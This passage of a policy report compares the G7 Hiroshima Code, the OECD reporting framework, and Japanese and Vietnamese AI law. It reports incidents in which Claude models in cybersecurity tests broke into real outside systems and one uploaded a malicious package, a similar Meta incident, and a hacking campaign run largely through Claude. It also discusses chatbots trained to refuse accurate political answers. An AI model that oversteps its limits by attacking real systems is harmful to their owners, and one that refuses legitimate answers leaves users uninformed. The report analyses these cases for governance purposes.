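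No Vietnamese organisation is on the list. The eligibility rules may be part of the reason, because a country's membership of the Friends Group does not make its organisations eligible. Vietnam is not an OECD member, so a company based there would be eligible only if Vietnam qualified through the Global Partnership or the Recommendation. The Japanese arm of the Vietnamese group FPT has an easier route because it is based in an OECD country.

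### What the reports contain

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary (2025), many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risk, including tests in which people try to trick a model and AI tools that help to examine a model's behaviour. The reports are useful for learning which methods are popular, but they are weaker evidence that the methods work, because the organisations described their own practices and nobody verified their accounts.

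Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted how much the reports varied, partly because the form had so little structure. Hersey also noted that organisations often cited European Union legislation as an influence on their governance. Some of the practices in the reports may therefore owe more to binding law than to the voluntary Code.

The most thorough outside study is by Bogen and colleagues, who read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that reporting could push a company with immature procedures to improve them, and that it gave a large company a reason to coordinate teams that might otherwise not share information.

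But they also found the reports hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. Several marked questions as "not applicable". A hospital choosing between two suppliers could read both reports and still not know which had tested its product more carefully.

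Some of this should improve with version 2.0, which asks organisations to state their role. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, which should show whether the new form has helped. Ranking the reports would also make them comparable, but researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they suggested this to organisations that had reported.

### A test case: Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

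A real failure is a better guide to what the Code can do than the Code's wording. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

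Action 1 applies most directly. The G7 asks developers to test for offensive cyber capabilities, so Anthropic was following the Code's recommendation when it ran the tests. But the tests should take place "in secure environments", and a test system accidentally connected to the internet is hard to describe as secure. The G7 did not explain what makes an environment secure, and the Code includes no instructions to cut the connection, have a colleague check that it was cut, or stop the test once a model reached a real address.

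Action 4 also applies, and Anthropic did most of what the G7 asks by publishing an account of the incidents and of why the models behaved as they did. The Code sets no deadlines, so it is impossible to say under it whether Anthropic published fast enough. The G7 mentions sharing information with other developers, researchers, public authorities and the public, but omits the owner of a system that a model has broken into, who probably needs the information first.

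The other actions fit this incident less well. Action 2 covers incidents after release, so it applies only if the model was already in use outside the company. That limit is strange, because the damage to someone's system is the same whether or not the model had been released. Action 6 is about protecting a developer's models from intruders and disloyal staff, but in this case a model got into other people's systems. Action 5 fits better, since Anthropic's risk management policies should cover how it sets up a dangerous test and who approves it. Action 3 will matter when Anthropic reports on its next significant release, because that report should include the results of evaluations and red-teaming.

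A report under the OECD framework would have added little to what is known about the incidents. The OECD published Anthropic's latest report on 2 October but dates it to the second quarter of 2026, so it almost certainly does not cover them. Anthropic's own assessment also describes the events more directly than answers about general practice could. The OECD could ask for an extra report, but there is no public sign that it has.

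The framework could help more after an incident. In its next report, Anthropic could explain how it now isolates its tests, and readers could compare its answer with those of OpenAI and Microsoft. A year later, they could check whether the practice had continued. The rule on removal might also matter. If a developer had reported that it kept dangerous tests away from the internet, an incident like these would be a reason to ask whether it had acted inconsistently with its report. Someone outside the OECD would probably have to ask, because OECD staff do not check the substance of reports.

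### Is a voluntary code worth having?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point first to its speed, but publishing a text quickly doesn't mean companies will change their practices quickly. The G7 agreed its texts within months of the Hiroshima summit, and the OECD updated the questionnaire to cover AI agents about fifteen months after launching it. Few legislatures could match that pace. Yet three years after the G7 asked for secure test environments in 2023, a leading developer had connected dangerous tests to the internet by mistake. A law might not have prevented this, but it could have required an inspection afterwards.

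The Friends Group's wide membership is a good argument for the process. It includes the United States, India, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, which would have struggled to agree on a binding text. Membership gives their officials a reason to meet and a common subject to discuss. Critics can reply that so many governments joined because joining requires nothing of them. About half of the members came to the meeting in March, and the 2026 reports came from only nine countries. China was not among the members that MIC named in October 2025. No Chinese developer is on the OECD's list, although Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download.

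Some evidence also suggests that the Process has given governments a common vocabulary. In their October 2026 statement, G7 ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, before and after putting a model on the market, in wording close to that of Action 1. Shared terms could make it much easier for Vietnam and Japan, whose domestic rules differ, to start discussing testing. However, shared terms alone don't advance that discussion very much. The companies in the first round of reports all answered the same questions and still disagreed about whether the questions concerned a company or a model.

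The first objection is that the reports aren't checked, which the OECD more or less concedes in its own disclaimer. A defender can answer that publishing the reports lets others check them. A customer can ask a supplier to prove what it reported, and a former employee or a journalist can show that it was false. This works for claims that leave public evidence, but it works badly for the claims that matter most to safety, such as how a company isolates a dangerous test, because outsiders normally hear about those only when something has gone wrong or the company decides to tell them.

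Critics also object that nobody is penalised. Removal from a web page is a mild penalty, and it does not affect a company that never reported. The usual reply is that the Code can set out what organisations should do while national law provides the penalties. The G7 itself presented the Code as something for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. This reply is sound for countries that go on to legislate, but the Code offers little protection in countries that do not.

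The hardest objection to answer is that organisations are more likely to volunteer a report if their safety work is presentable. Meta is not on the OECD's list, yet CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had an incident much like Anthropic's. Defenders can fairly say that several of the largest developers take part and that their reports put some pressure on the rest. So far that pressure has not brought in Meta, and because the framework is voluntary, the OECD cannot compel it to report.

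## What Japan means by safe and trustworthy AI

At home, Japan governs AI much as the G7 does through the Hiroshima texts, by telling companies what good practice looks like and mostly leaving them to follow it. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but as enacted it bans no use of AI and contains no penalties. Officials describe what they expect of companies in two sets of guidelines. The cabinet sets out its own programme in a Basic Plan, which it intends to revise about once a year.

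### How Japan arrived at a law without penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled that it preferred strong regulation of AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A year later an expert group recommended a milder approach, in which the government would issue guidelines and survey how people were using AI, while considering the effect on business. According to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025), those recommendations led to the bill that became the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025). Officials call it the AI Act, and it came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as an "innovation-first" approach.

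In its outline of the act, Japan's Cabinet Office gave two reasons for legislating: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about it. Officials see the two as connected, because people who distrust AI will not use it, and a country that uses little AI gets less practice in building it. Safety is therefore partly a way to get people to adopt AI.

### Three words and their definitions

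In its official English translation, the act refers to "appropriate" research and use and does not contain the words "safe" or "trustworthy". Legislators left the government to explain what "appropriate" means. The prime minister and cabinet, meeting as the AI Strategic Headquarters, did so in December 2025. *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) lists ten elements to consider, including safety, security, fairness, transparency and privacy.

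Safety means that the use of AI does not harm people's lives, bodies or property. The Headquarters also counts harm to a person's freedom and honour, for example from a fake sexual image. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), by MIC and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, adds harm to minds and to the environment. The two ministries also name three technical qualities that a safe system needs: reliability (its outputs should be accurate enough for the job), robustness (it should keep performing when conditions change) and controllability (people should be able to monitor it and step in).

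A secure AI system resists malicious manipulation that would make it behave unexpectedly or shut down. The two ministries accept that nobody can remove every weakness, so they ask for reasonable protection by the standards of the time.

In the earlier example, a hospital uses AI to read medical images. If the system starts missing tumours because the hospital has bought a new scanner, the hospital has a safety problem, specifically a lack of robustness. If the system misses tumours because an intruder has altered the images, the hospital has a security problem. The patient suffers the same harm in both cases, but different people have to fix each problem.

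"Trustworthy" is harder to define. The cabinet's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) describes making AI trustworthy by ensuring transparency, fairness and safety, among other things. It also calls trustworthiness a value that Japanese society has long cultivated and could turn into a competitive advantage. In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, Tanabe (2026) compared the idea with the OECD's AI principles and found a strong emphasis on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. So the word describes a system that people can justifiably rely on, but Japan also uses it as a national brand. Buyers have reason to care about the first meaning and to ask for evidence that a system meets it.

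The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the government's technical body in this field, uses "AI safety" broadly. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the term covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency as well as protection from harm. That is close to what the cabinet means by trustworthiness. If Vietnam and Japan agree to compare safety tests, they will first have to decide whether a test for biased answers counts as a safety test.

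The Headquarters set no single standard of appropriateness, reasoning that the risks of AI change, unknown ones may appear, and society's tolerance for them may shift. It therefore asks each organisation to decide what is suitable for its size, its role and the risks of its system. This is sensible for a small firm with a harmless product, but it leaves the guideline as open to interpretation as the Hiroshima Code.

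### What the government can do under the act

The main power is in Article 16. Suppose a company sells an app that copies actors' voices without permission. Officials can collect information about the app, analyse how it has infringed people's rights and consider how to respond. They can then give the company guidance and advice, and provide information to it and to others. The wording seems broad enough to allow a public warning that names the app. Officials may also take "other necessary measures", but they have no power under the article to fine the company, search its offices or order it to withdraw the product.

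Companies' one duty is in Article 7, under which businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, whereas citizens need only try to. Refusing carries no penalty, so the pressure on a company comes mainly from publicity and its wish to stay on good terms with the ministries that regulate the rest of its business. The December guideline also covers overseas businesses, so officials expect the same conduct from a Vietnamese developer selling its product in Japan.

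The government also has influence as a customer, because suppliers can ignore its guidelines but have to meet its conditions to win a contract. By July 2026 it was rolling out its own generative AI service to 180,000 employees, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The cabinet wants ministries to buy AI in a way that makes the products on the market safer.

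### What other laws cover

The act is only one part of the law that applies to AI in Japan. The two ministries remind companies that they must still obey laws on personal information, intellectual property and their own industries. Some of these laws carry penalties, and the government has been adapting them to AI.

Privacy law is the clearest example of Japan making AI development easier while keeping enforceable rules. Parliament amended the personal information law in 2026. Organisations will no longer need a person's consent to pass on personal data if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The exemption carries its own obligations, with penalties for breaking them. In July the privacy regulator was still preparing the detailed rules.

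The government applies existing law to copyright questions about AI and issues guidance on how that law applies. The two ministries tell companies to keep pirated works out of their training data. The Headquarters considers it "desirable" for developers to answer requests to disclose what they trained on. If the answer is a trade secret, it expects them only to consider and discuss the request sincerely. An illustrator who suspects that a company has copied her work may therefore get a discussion but no information, and would then have to use ordinary copyright law.

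Liability for accidents is less settled. In December 2025 the cabinet told ministries to consider who should be liable under civil law when AI causes damage. Seven months later, in the second plan, it still described this as a matter to examine. AI agents had made the question harder because it can be unclear who is responsible for what an agent does. The cabinet also planned guidelines on how the law of civil wrongs applies to copied voices, and said it would examine whether new legislation was needed. It is therefore uncertain whether the actors would win a case against the owner of the voice-copying app.

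### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The government set up J-AISI in February 2024, after the G7 agreed the Hiroshima texts. According to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), its three roles are to help the government with research and standards, bring together Japanese work on AI safety, and work with similar bodies abroad. It is not a regulator. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research and technical organisations, one of which houses its secretariat. Its director, Murakami Akiko, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

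J-AISI is small compared with its British counterpart. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper on strengthening the institute, lists 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs elsewhere, and a supplementary budget of 380 million yen for fiscal 2024 (about US$2.5 million). The British institute had about 200 people and an initial budget of £100 million. Japan then raised its spending sharply, with 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to strengthen J-AISI. Prime Minister Takaichi wants the institute to reach 200 staff, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for only 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Hiring may be harder than funding, because AI specialists are scarce and J-AISI has complained that civil service pay rules make them difficult to recruit.

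J-AISI's best-known products are two guides, both updated in March 2025. One sets out what to look for when evaluating an AI system, and now covers systems that handle images as well as text. The other explains red-teaming. J-AISI tried the method on a prototype system and added detailed procedures and sample reports that inexperienced companies can copy.

In September 2025 J-AISI released a free testing tool based on the guides. The tool includes test questions and data because companies had found it difficult to turn general advice into test questions. Anyone can change its code, and about ten companies later joined a task force to suggest improvements. The hospital's supplier could use the tool before each release, but would need to add its own medical tests. The supplier has no duty to show anyone the results.

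In its April 2026 paper, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or assess models itself. Contractors such as NEC had built a tool for J-AISI to publish under its own name, and a research institute had supplied test data. J-AISI also had not checked models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control. The Cabinet Office had a reason to stress these weaknesses because it was arguing for a larger institute, but its examples were specific and fit a body of about 30 people.

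Besides its guides, J-AISI plans to build a test environment and use it to check for dangers, including whether advanced models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also plans to advise on a scheme in which outside bodies certify AI products. Certification would be a considerable change because buyers could then rely on more than the supplier's word.

J-AISI belongs to an international network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore. The network first met in November 2024 and has run joint tests since then. One was on how to evaluate models in different languages, an area of the network's work that Japan leads. In October 2025 J-AISI also signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information on evaluating models and work on tests together. The memorandum gives J-AISI a contact inside a leading developer, but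 the published summary includes no right to test a model before release. Members of Japan's ruling party want developers around the world to ask J-AISI to test their models before release.

### Taking the approach to Southeast Asia

In both Basic Plans, the cabinet made MIC the lead ministry for strengthening cooperation with ASEAN through the Friends Group and other diplomatic occasions. MIC does much of its work in the region under this domestic mandate, including its January 2026 statement with ASEAN's digital ministers and its work with Singapore to compare the Hiroshima Code with ASEAN's guide. The second plan also includes help with training, institutions and AI models that reflect local languages, as well as support for Japanese AI companies that want to sell abroad.

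Training is the most practical part. J-AISI's report for 2025 lists a joint programme with Japan's aid agency, JICA, and the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre. In January 2026, J-AISI joined a red-teaming challenge in Singapore and brought Japanese security companies. MIC also supports AI governance projects through an expert centre in Tokyo, which opened in July 2024 as part of the Global Partnership on AI.

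Vietnam has so far been peripheral to J-AISI's work. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member of the testing network, and J-AISI named ASEAN and Malaysia, but not Vietnam, among the main partners it exchanged views with. The Cabinet Office has proposed expanding the network by helping emerging economies, including those in Southeast Asia, build technical skills. Vietnamese companies can already use the guides, which are available in English, and the tool, which is free. They would probably have to write their own test questions in Vietnamese, because much of J-AISI's work concerns answers in Japanese.

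Japan's neighbours can adopt the methods it is offering without adopting its preference for voluntary rules. The two ministries tell companies that work across borders to obey local law, so a Japanese supplier in Hanoi has to follow Vietnam's binding requirements even where Japan would only have given advice.

### The case for light regulation

The two ministries use the business guidelines to argue for soft law. AI can help with serious problems, such as the shortage of workers in an ageing country. Laws take time to write and enforce, while the technology keeps changing. Detailed obligations might also discourage useful inventions. The ministries therefore prefer to set goals and let companies find the best way to reach them.

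The strongest part of this argument is that caution can also harm people. A rural hospital may have no specialist to read its scans. If a rule required a specialist to check every result, the hospital could not use the AI system, and its patients would have neither a specialist nor AI to read their scans. J-AISI's task force calls the general problem "safe but inconvenient AI", which the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) says drives users away and makes products too expensive to sustain.

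The ministries also think companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a company may lose business if the public considers its efforts inadequate. This pressure works best on well-known firms whose customers can see what went wrong, and less well when the person harmed isn't a customer, as with the actor whose voice the app copied.

The record supports the claim about speed, as it does for the Hiroshima texts. The ministries published the business guidelines in April 2024 and had updated them twice by March 2026, by which time they covered AI agents and robots that act on their own. The cabinet replaced its first Basic Plan in less than seven months.

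But some duties don't go out of date as models change, such as reporting serious accidents, keeping test records and showing them to an authority on request. The speed of change is a good argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but a much weaker one against a law that requires companies to be open about the tests they chose. The ministries already recommend keeping records, so the remaining disagreement is over whether to make it compulsory.

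### Has goodwill been enough?

Like the Hiroshima reports, the guidelines are voluntary, so careless companies can ignore them. By March 2026, nine Japanese companies had submitted reports under the Hiroshima framework, and more than 30 organisations had joined J-AISI's working groups on practical uses of AI. This is respectable participation for voluntary work, but it covers a tiny part of Japanese business. The cabinet has not said in either plan how many companies follow the guidelines.

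The approach has not prevented new disputes either. In July 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged that cases had arisen in the previous six months that may have infringed copyright or people's rights over their images and voices. It did not say how many there were or whether the companies involved had followed the guidelines. These cases show that the guidelines are not sufficient, but they do not show that penalties would have worked better, since such cases also arise in countries with stricter laws.

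The argument about goodwill does not cover every danger. In its April paper, the Cabinet Office summarised a November 2025 report in which Anthropic said a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of a hacking campaign, with people doing only 10–20% of the work. No Japanese guideline or fine would have deterred that group. Better testing before release and quick sharing of information might have helped, and these require a capable institute more than a stricter law.

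The government's own behaviour is perhaps the best evidence that officials do not think goodwill is enough. The government still uses voluntary rules but no longer relies on them alone. It put penalties into the privacy amendment, gave J-AISI far more money, and promised better advice for people harmed by AI. The cabinet also committed in the second plan to keeping the AI Act under review. Under the April paper, J-AISI would help draft binding rules as well as voluntary ones if they become necessary.

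## What Vietnam means by safe and trustworthy AI

Vietnam gives companies legal duties, while Japan mostly advises them. The National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). The law covers many of the same harms to people as Japan's guidelines, as well as harm to national security and public order. A system can therefore count as unsafe in Vietnam even if it has not hurt any of its users.

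### A law in a hurry

Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force when its law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law replaced the AI rules in a broader law on the digital technology industry. That broader law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so its AI rules lasted two months.

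According to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen Manh Hung, then minister of science and technology, told deputies that the law's strict safeguards for high-risk systems drew on European and South Korean models and that its measures to promote AI resembled Japan's. The law became milder before it passed. VietNamNet described a draft with a fourth class of "unacceptable" systems and fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue. Legislators replaced the fourth class with a list of prohibited acts and left the size of fines to the government.

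Lawmakers left much else to the government too. MOST published a draft decree on 4 February and took comments until 9 February, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases draft guiding decree under AI law* (2026). BSA, a software industry group, complained in *Vietnam* (2026) that this was far too short. The final text, Decree 142, took effect on 1 May, two months after the law. Companies that launched a product during those two months had duties but no detailed instructions on how to meet them. The list of high-risk systems, Decision 33, followed on 30 June and took effect on 15 August.

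AI systems that were running before 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply with the law, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Officials can still suspend any they think could cause serious harm. New systems have no grace period. Much of the AI already in use in Vietnam therefore does not have to comply yet, so enforcement in 2026 is a poor guide to how strictly the authorities will apply the law.

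### What the law protects

In the official English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 3 defines eight terms, but not "safe" or "trustworthy". Readers have to infer what those two words mean from the other articles.

Under the principles in Article 4, AI should serve people and not replace human authority, and people should be able to oversee its decisions and step in. Systems should be fair, transparent and secure, and should respect Vietnam's ethical standards and cultural values. Japan's ministries would accept most of this. But the article also lists national interests and national security alongside human rights and privacy, without setting an order of priority for when they conflict.

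The law's definitions also cover the state's interests. A system is high-risk if it could significantly harm someone's life or health, or if it could harm national security or the public interest. A "serious incident" can be an injury, a breach of human rights or a disturbance of public order. But AI used solely for defence, security or encryption is exempt from the law, so the security services' own systems can avoid its checks, even though national security is a ground for restricting a company's system.

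The closest match to Japan's idea of safety is in Article 26. It tells the minister of science and technology to issue an ethical framework on the principle that AI should be reliable and should not harm people's lives, health, honour, dignity or mental well-being. The state only encourages companies to follow that framework. What they must not do is in Article 7, which prohibits, among other things:

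- using AI for acts that other laws already forbid
- imitating real people or events to deceive people deliberately and systematically, where this causes serious harm
- exploiting the weaknesses of children, elderly people, ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups to cause harm
- creating or spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety
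- disabling the means by which people oversee and control a system.

### Who decides how risky a system is

The law sorts AI systems into three risk tiers, legal classes that fix what companies must do.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before use | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It could significantly harm life, health, rights, the public interest or national security | Dossier, notice to MOST and conformity assessment | Periodic inspections, and more if officials suspect a violation |
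| Medium | It could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI | Dossier and notice to MOST | Reports, random checks or independent assessments |
| Low | It fits neither of the other tiers | Classification by the provider only | Checks after an incident or complaint, or where safety requires |

The provider chooses the tier. A provider is whoever offers the system under its own name, even if another company built it. For the upper two tiers, the provider writes a dossier on the system's purpose, users, main data and risk controls, then notifies MOST through a national web portal. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the portal issues an identification code automatically, so a product can go on sale before any official has read its dossier. If officials later find a false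 or mistaken declaration, they can order a new classification or suspend the system.

The government's list of high-risk AI systems limits this freedom. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reported that the list names 46 systems, 31 of them in transport. Those in transport include vehicles that drive without human oversight and systems that direct traffic signals. Seven concern ethnic and religious affairs, such as software that ranks applications for policy benefits. Three are in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation.

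The list's two healthcare entries cover AI in robots that perform or assist in surgery. They do not cover systems that read medical images, like the one in the hospital that Hayashi visited, although a missed tumour is a serious harm to health. Decree 142 ties the high-risk tier to the list, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026), so the supplier of such a system could probably choose a lower tier and avoid a conformity assessment. Article 6 calls for stricter risk management throughout healthcare and leaves ministries to write the details, so the health ministry has a way to close the gap.

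### Checks, labels and accidents

A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the law's requirements. For high-risk systems, these include managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping logs and making sure a person can intervene. The prime minister decides which systems need a certificate from a recognised outside body. Providers of the rest may assess themselves.

The law does not require a specific level of accuracy or a particular test. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins were still waiting for official guidance on how to carry out assessments. Without an agreed method, a self-assessment is much like a report under the Hiroshima framework, except that a provider who skips the self-assessment breaks the law.

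Vietnam's labelling rules require providers to put a machine-readable mark on audio, images and video that their AI systems generate. Companies that publish AI content must tell the public if it could mislead them about real people or events, and must visibly label imitations of a real person's face or voice. Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content* lists exemptions for translation, summaries and spelling correction that keep the original meaning.

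Vietnam's rules go furthest beyond the Hiroshima Code in reporting incidents, for which the Code sets no deadline. Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) must send a first report within 72 hours of an urgent incident, or within five working days of any other serious incident. They must send a fuller report within 15 days. According to MLex, the government gave companies more time than it had first proposed.

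The law also sets out who pays for harm. For example, if a surgical robot injures a patient although the hospital and the supplier both followed the rules, Article 29 requires the hospital to compensate the patient first. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the supplier. It is exempt only if the patient caused the injury on purpose, or in cases such as a natural disaster. Japan has not yet settled who pays in such situations.

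### Foreign providers and test environments

The law applies to foreign companies that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. A Japanese company that supplies a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in the country. If the system also needs an outside certificate, the company must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 does not clarify how this applies to services provided from abroad. Article 14 imposes these duties only for high-risk systems, so the provider of an ordinary foreign chatbot does not need a contact point or representative in Vietnam under this law.

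Companies can ask to try a system in a sandbox, a test under official supervision with lighter rules. Tran Anh Tu, a deputy head of department at MOST, explained the procedure in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). The company applies to a province, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security, depending on the case. If the authority approves, it issues a certificate that sets the trial's place, length, scale and safety requirements, and specifies which rules are relaxed and what will lead the authority to stop the trial.

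The certificate does not permit a commercial launch afterwards, and a company that goes outside its terms loses the protection. But officials may accept the results of a successful trial towards a conformity assessment or reduce the company's later duties. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, approves trials at the most sensitive of the three sandbox levels, according to the law firm VCI Legal.

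### The authorities, and the missing institute

MOST leads the state's work on AI. It receives notices, advises on classification and prepares much of the detailed regulation. Other ministries supervise AI in their own fields, and provinces supervise it in their own territory. Decree 142 spreads responsibility over several authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A draft of the law included a National AI Commission with powers to inspect companies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but the adopted law does not mention one.

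The law does not create an AI safety institute either, and Trang's institute at MOST works on policy. Technical testing will have to come from the recognised assessment bodies and from the testing centres that Article 24 encourages in technology zones. J-AISI will therefore find a ministry with legal powers in Vietnam, but no obvious counterpart to compare tests with.

MOST also has to promote the industry it supervises. In 2026 and 2027 it is to set up a national AI development fund and build clusters of AI companies, VietnamPlus reported. Japan's MIC has a similar double role, but it does not decide whether to suspend a company's product.

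### Cybersecurity, data and fines

Article 7 of the AI law prohibits building or running AI with data collected or used in breach of Vietnam's laws on cybersecurity and personal data. An accident that exposes patients' records can trigger reporting duties under all three laws. The government has removed some of the duplication by letting a company use an existing assessment of how it processes personal data in place of the AI dossier.

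The link matters most for penalties. Article 29 provides for fines, prosecution and compensation, and requires the government to set the fines. No decree setting fines specifically for the AI law has been found, though two decrees in related areas may partly apply.

Decree 330, on cybersecurity and personal data, dates from 19 August 2026, according to LuatVietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported that in May, while drafting penalties in these fields, the Ministry of Public Security cited rising abuse online and proposed tougher treatment of people who use AI to create and spread false content.

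Decree 401 covers the digital technology industry. It sets fines of 170 to 200 million dong for using the industry's activities to harm national security, public order, human rights or human life and health, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu'à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026). The top figure is about US$8,000, a tenth of the 2 billion dong ceiling in the draft AI law. Le Courrier gives the decree's effective date as 22 November 2026, while Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December.

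These decrees apply the same kind of penalty to harming a patient and harming public order. Officials know how to recognise an injured patient, but deciding whether a chatbot, for example, has harmed public order depends much more on their judgement.

### A chatbot that criticises the government

Suppose a user in Hanoi asks a chatbot whether the government handled a recent flood well. The chatbot replies that officials issued their warnings late and paid compensation slowly, and everything in the reply is true. (The case is invented.)

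A general chatbot fits the medium tier because people could mistake it for a person, and it is not among the 46 high-risk systems in the press account of the list. Its provider must notify MOST, make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and answer officials' questions about its design. The chatbot does not need a conformity assessment, and none of these duties concerns what it may say about politics.

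The ban on harmful false content does not apply either, at least on a plain reading, because the reply is not "falsified". However, Article 7 also prohibits using AI for acts that other laws forbid, and Vietnam's criminal code bans spreading material against the state. Prosecutors have wide discretion over what counts as such material, and the AI law does not narrow it. No independent body is responsible for deciding whether content is false.

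The rules on incidents could cover more than the ban does. If people share the reply and a crowd gathers outside a district office, officials might say the chatbot had caused a serious disturbance of public order. The definition of a serious incident does not require the content to be false. The provider would then have to correct or suspend the system and report to the authorities, who could also order the system to be taken offline. Inspectors may ask for system logs, which might include the user's question, although Article 31 requires such requests to be necessary and proportionate.

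Nobody needs to enforce any of this for it to have an effect. A company takes a small legal risk if its chatbot answers and none under this law if the chatbot declines, so the cautious choice is to train the model to avoid the subject. The user then learns nothing about the late warnings, which may matter a good deal to someone who lives beside the river.

### Is a safe answer the same in Hanoi and Tokyo?

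The Vietnamese and Japanese governments would agree on some kinds of unsafe AI. Both would call a chatbot unsafe if it falsely announced that a dam had burst and people crashed their cars as they fled, or if it gave dangerous medical advice, leaked personal data or helped someone build a weapon. Safety testers mostly look for problems like these.

The accurate but critical reply is different because Japan's guideline does not list embarrassment to a government as a harm, and Japan's constitution protects free speech and forbids censorship. Testers in Tokyo might check the reply for reliability, by asking whether the facts were right, or for fairness, by asking whether the chatbot criticised every party equally. An accurate, balanced reply would pass.

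Japanese authorities might even judge a refusal more harshly than the reply, because a chatbot that systematically hides criticism of those in power could count as a threat to democratic values under the Hiroshima Code. The Vietnamese authorities could regard the same refusal as responsible behaviour.

Japanese and Vietnamese testers could still work together on a Vietnamese-language model, but they would have to leave out political questions or record refusals without calling them right or wrong. Leaving the questions out is easier and would probably suit both ministries. However, a good result would then not show whether citizens can trust the model on public affairs, and readers of a joint document could not tell from the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" that political questions had been left out.

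### The objection, and Hanoi's reasons

Critics can object that terms such as "public order" let a government treat criticism as a safety problem. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International objected similarly to Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, saying it would help the authorities silence critics online. The AI law raises the same worry in a new form, because a company can now suppress an answer in advance for every user, and users may never know they missed anything.

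The Vietnamese government presents its reasons differently. In Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, Tran Van Son, a deputy director of the same MOST institute as Trang, described the law as a way to promote innovation and manage risks. The newspaper said that without a law, Vietnam had faced risks to personal data, errors in algorithms, unclear liability and dependence on foreign technology, and businesses had lacked a stable legal basis for investing. For the police, another reason is the spread of AI-made fakes, which can ruin a person's reputation or empty their bank account.

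Defenders of the ban can also point out that it covers only falsified content that could do serious harm. Article 4 promises respect for human rights and the constitution. The constitution recognises freedom of speech but leaves ordinary laws to govern how people exercise it. Japan is also concerned about disinformation.

These reasons justify rules against fraud and forged videos. They do not explain why the definition of an incident covers public order even when nothing false was said, or why the government has not exempted accurate reporting and opinion. The government could add these exemptions by decree without weakening its case against deepfakes, and until it does, the critics have the better argument about the text. In practice, officials may well concentrate on fraud.

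### What companies say about the cost

In a May 2026 letter to Prime Minister Le Minh Hung, five American business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, made the most detailed public complaint so far about the burden of complying. The letter, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), calls the law "groundbreaking" but warns that Decree 142 could delay new products and discourage investment.

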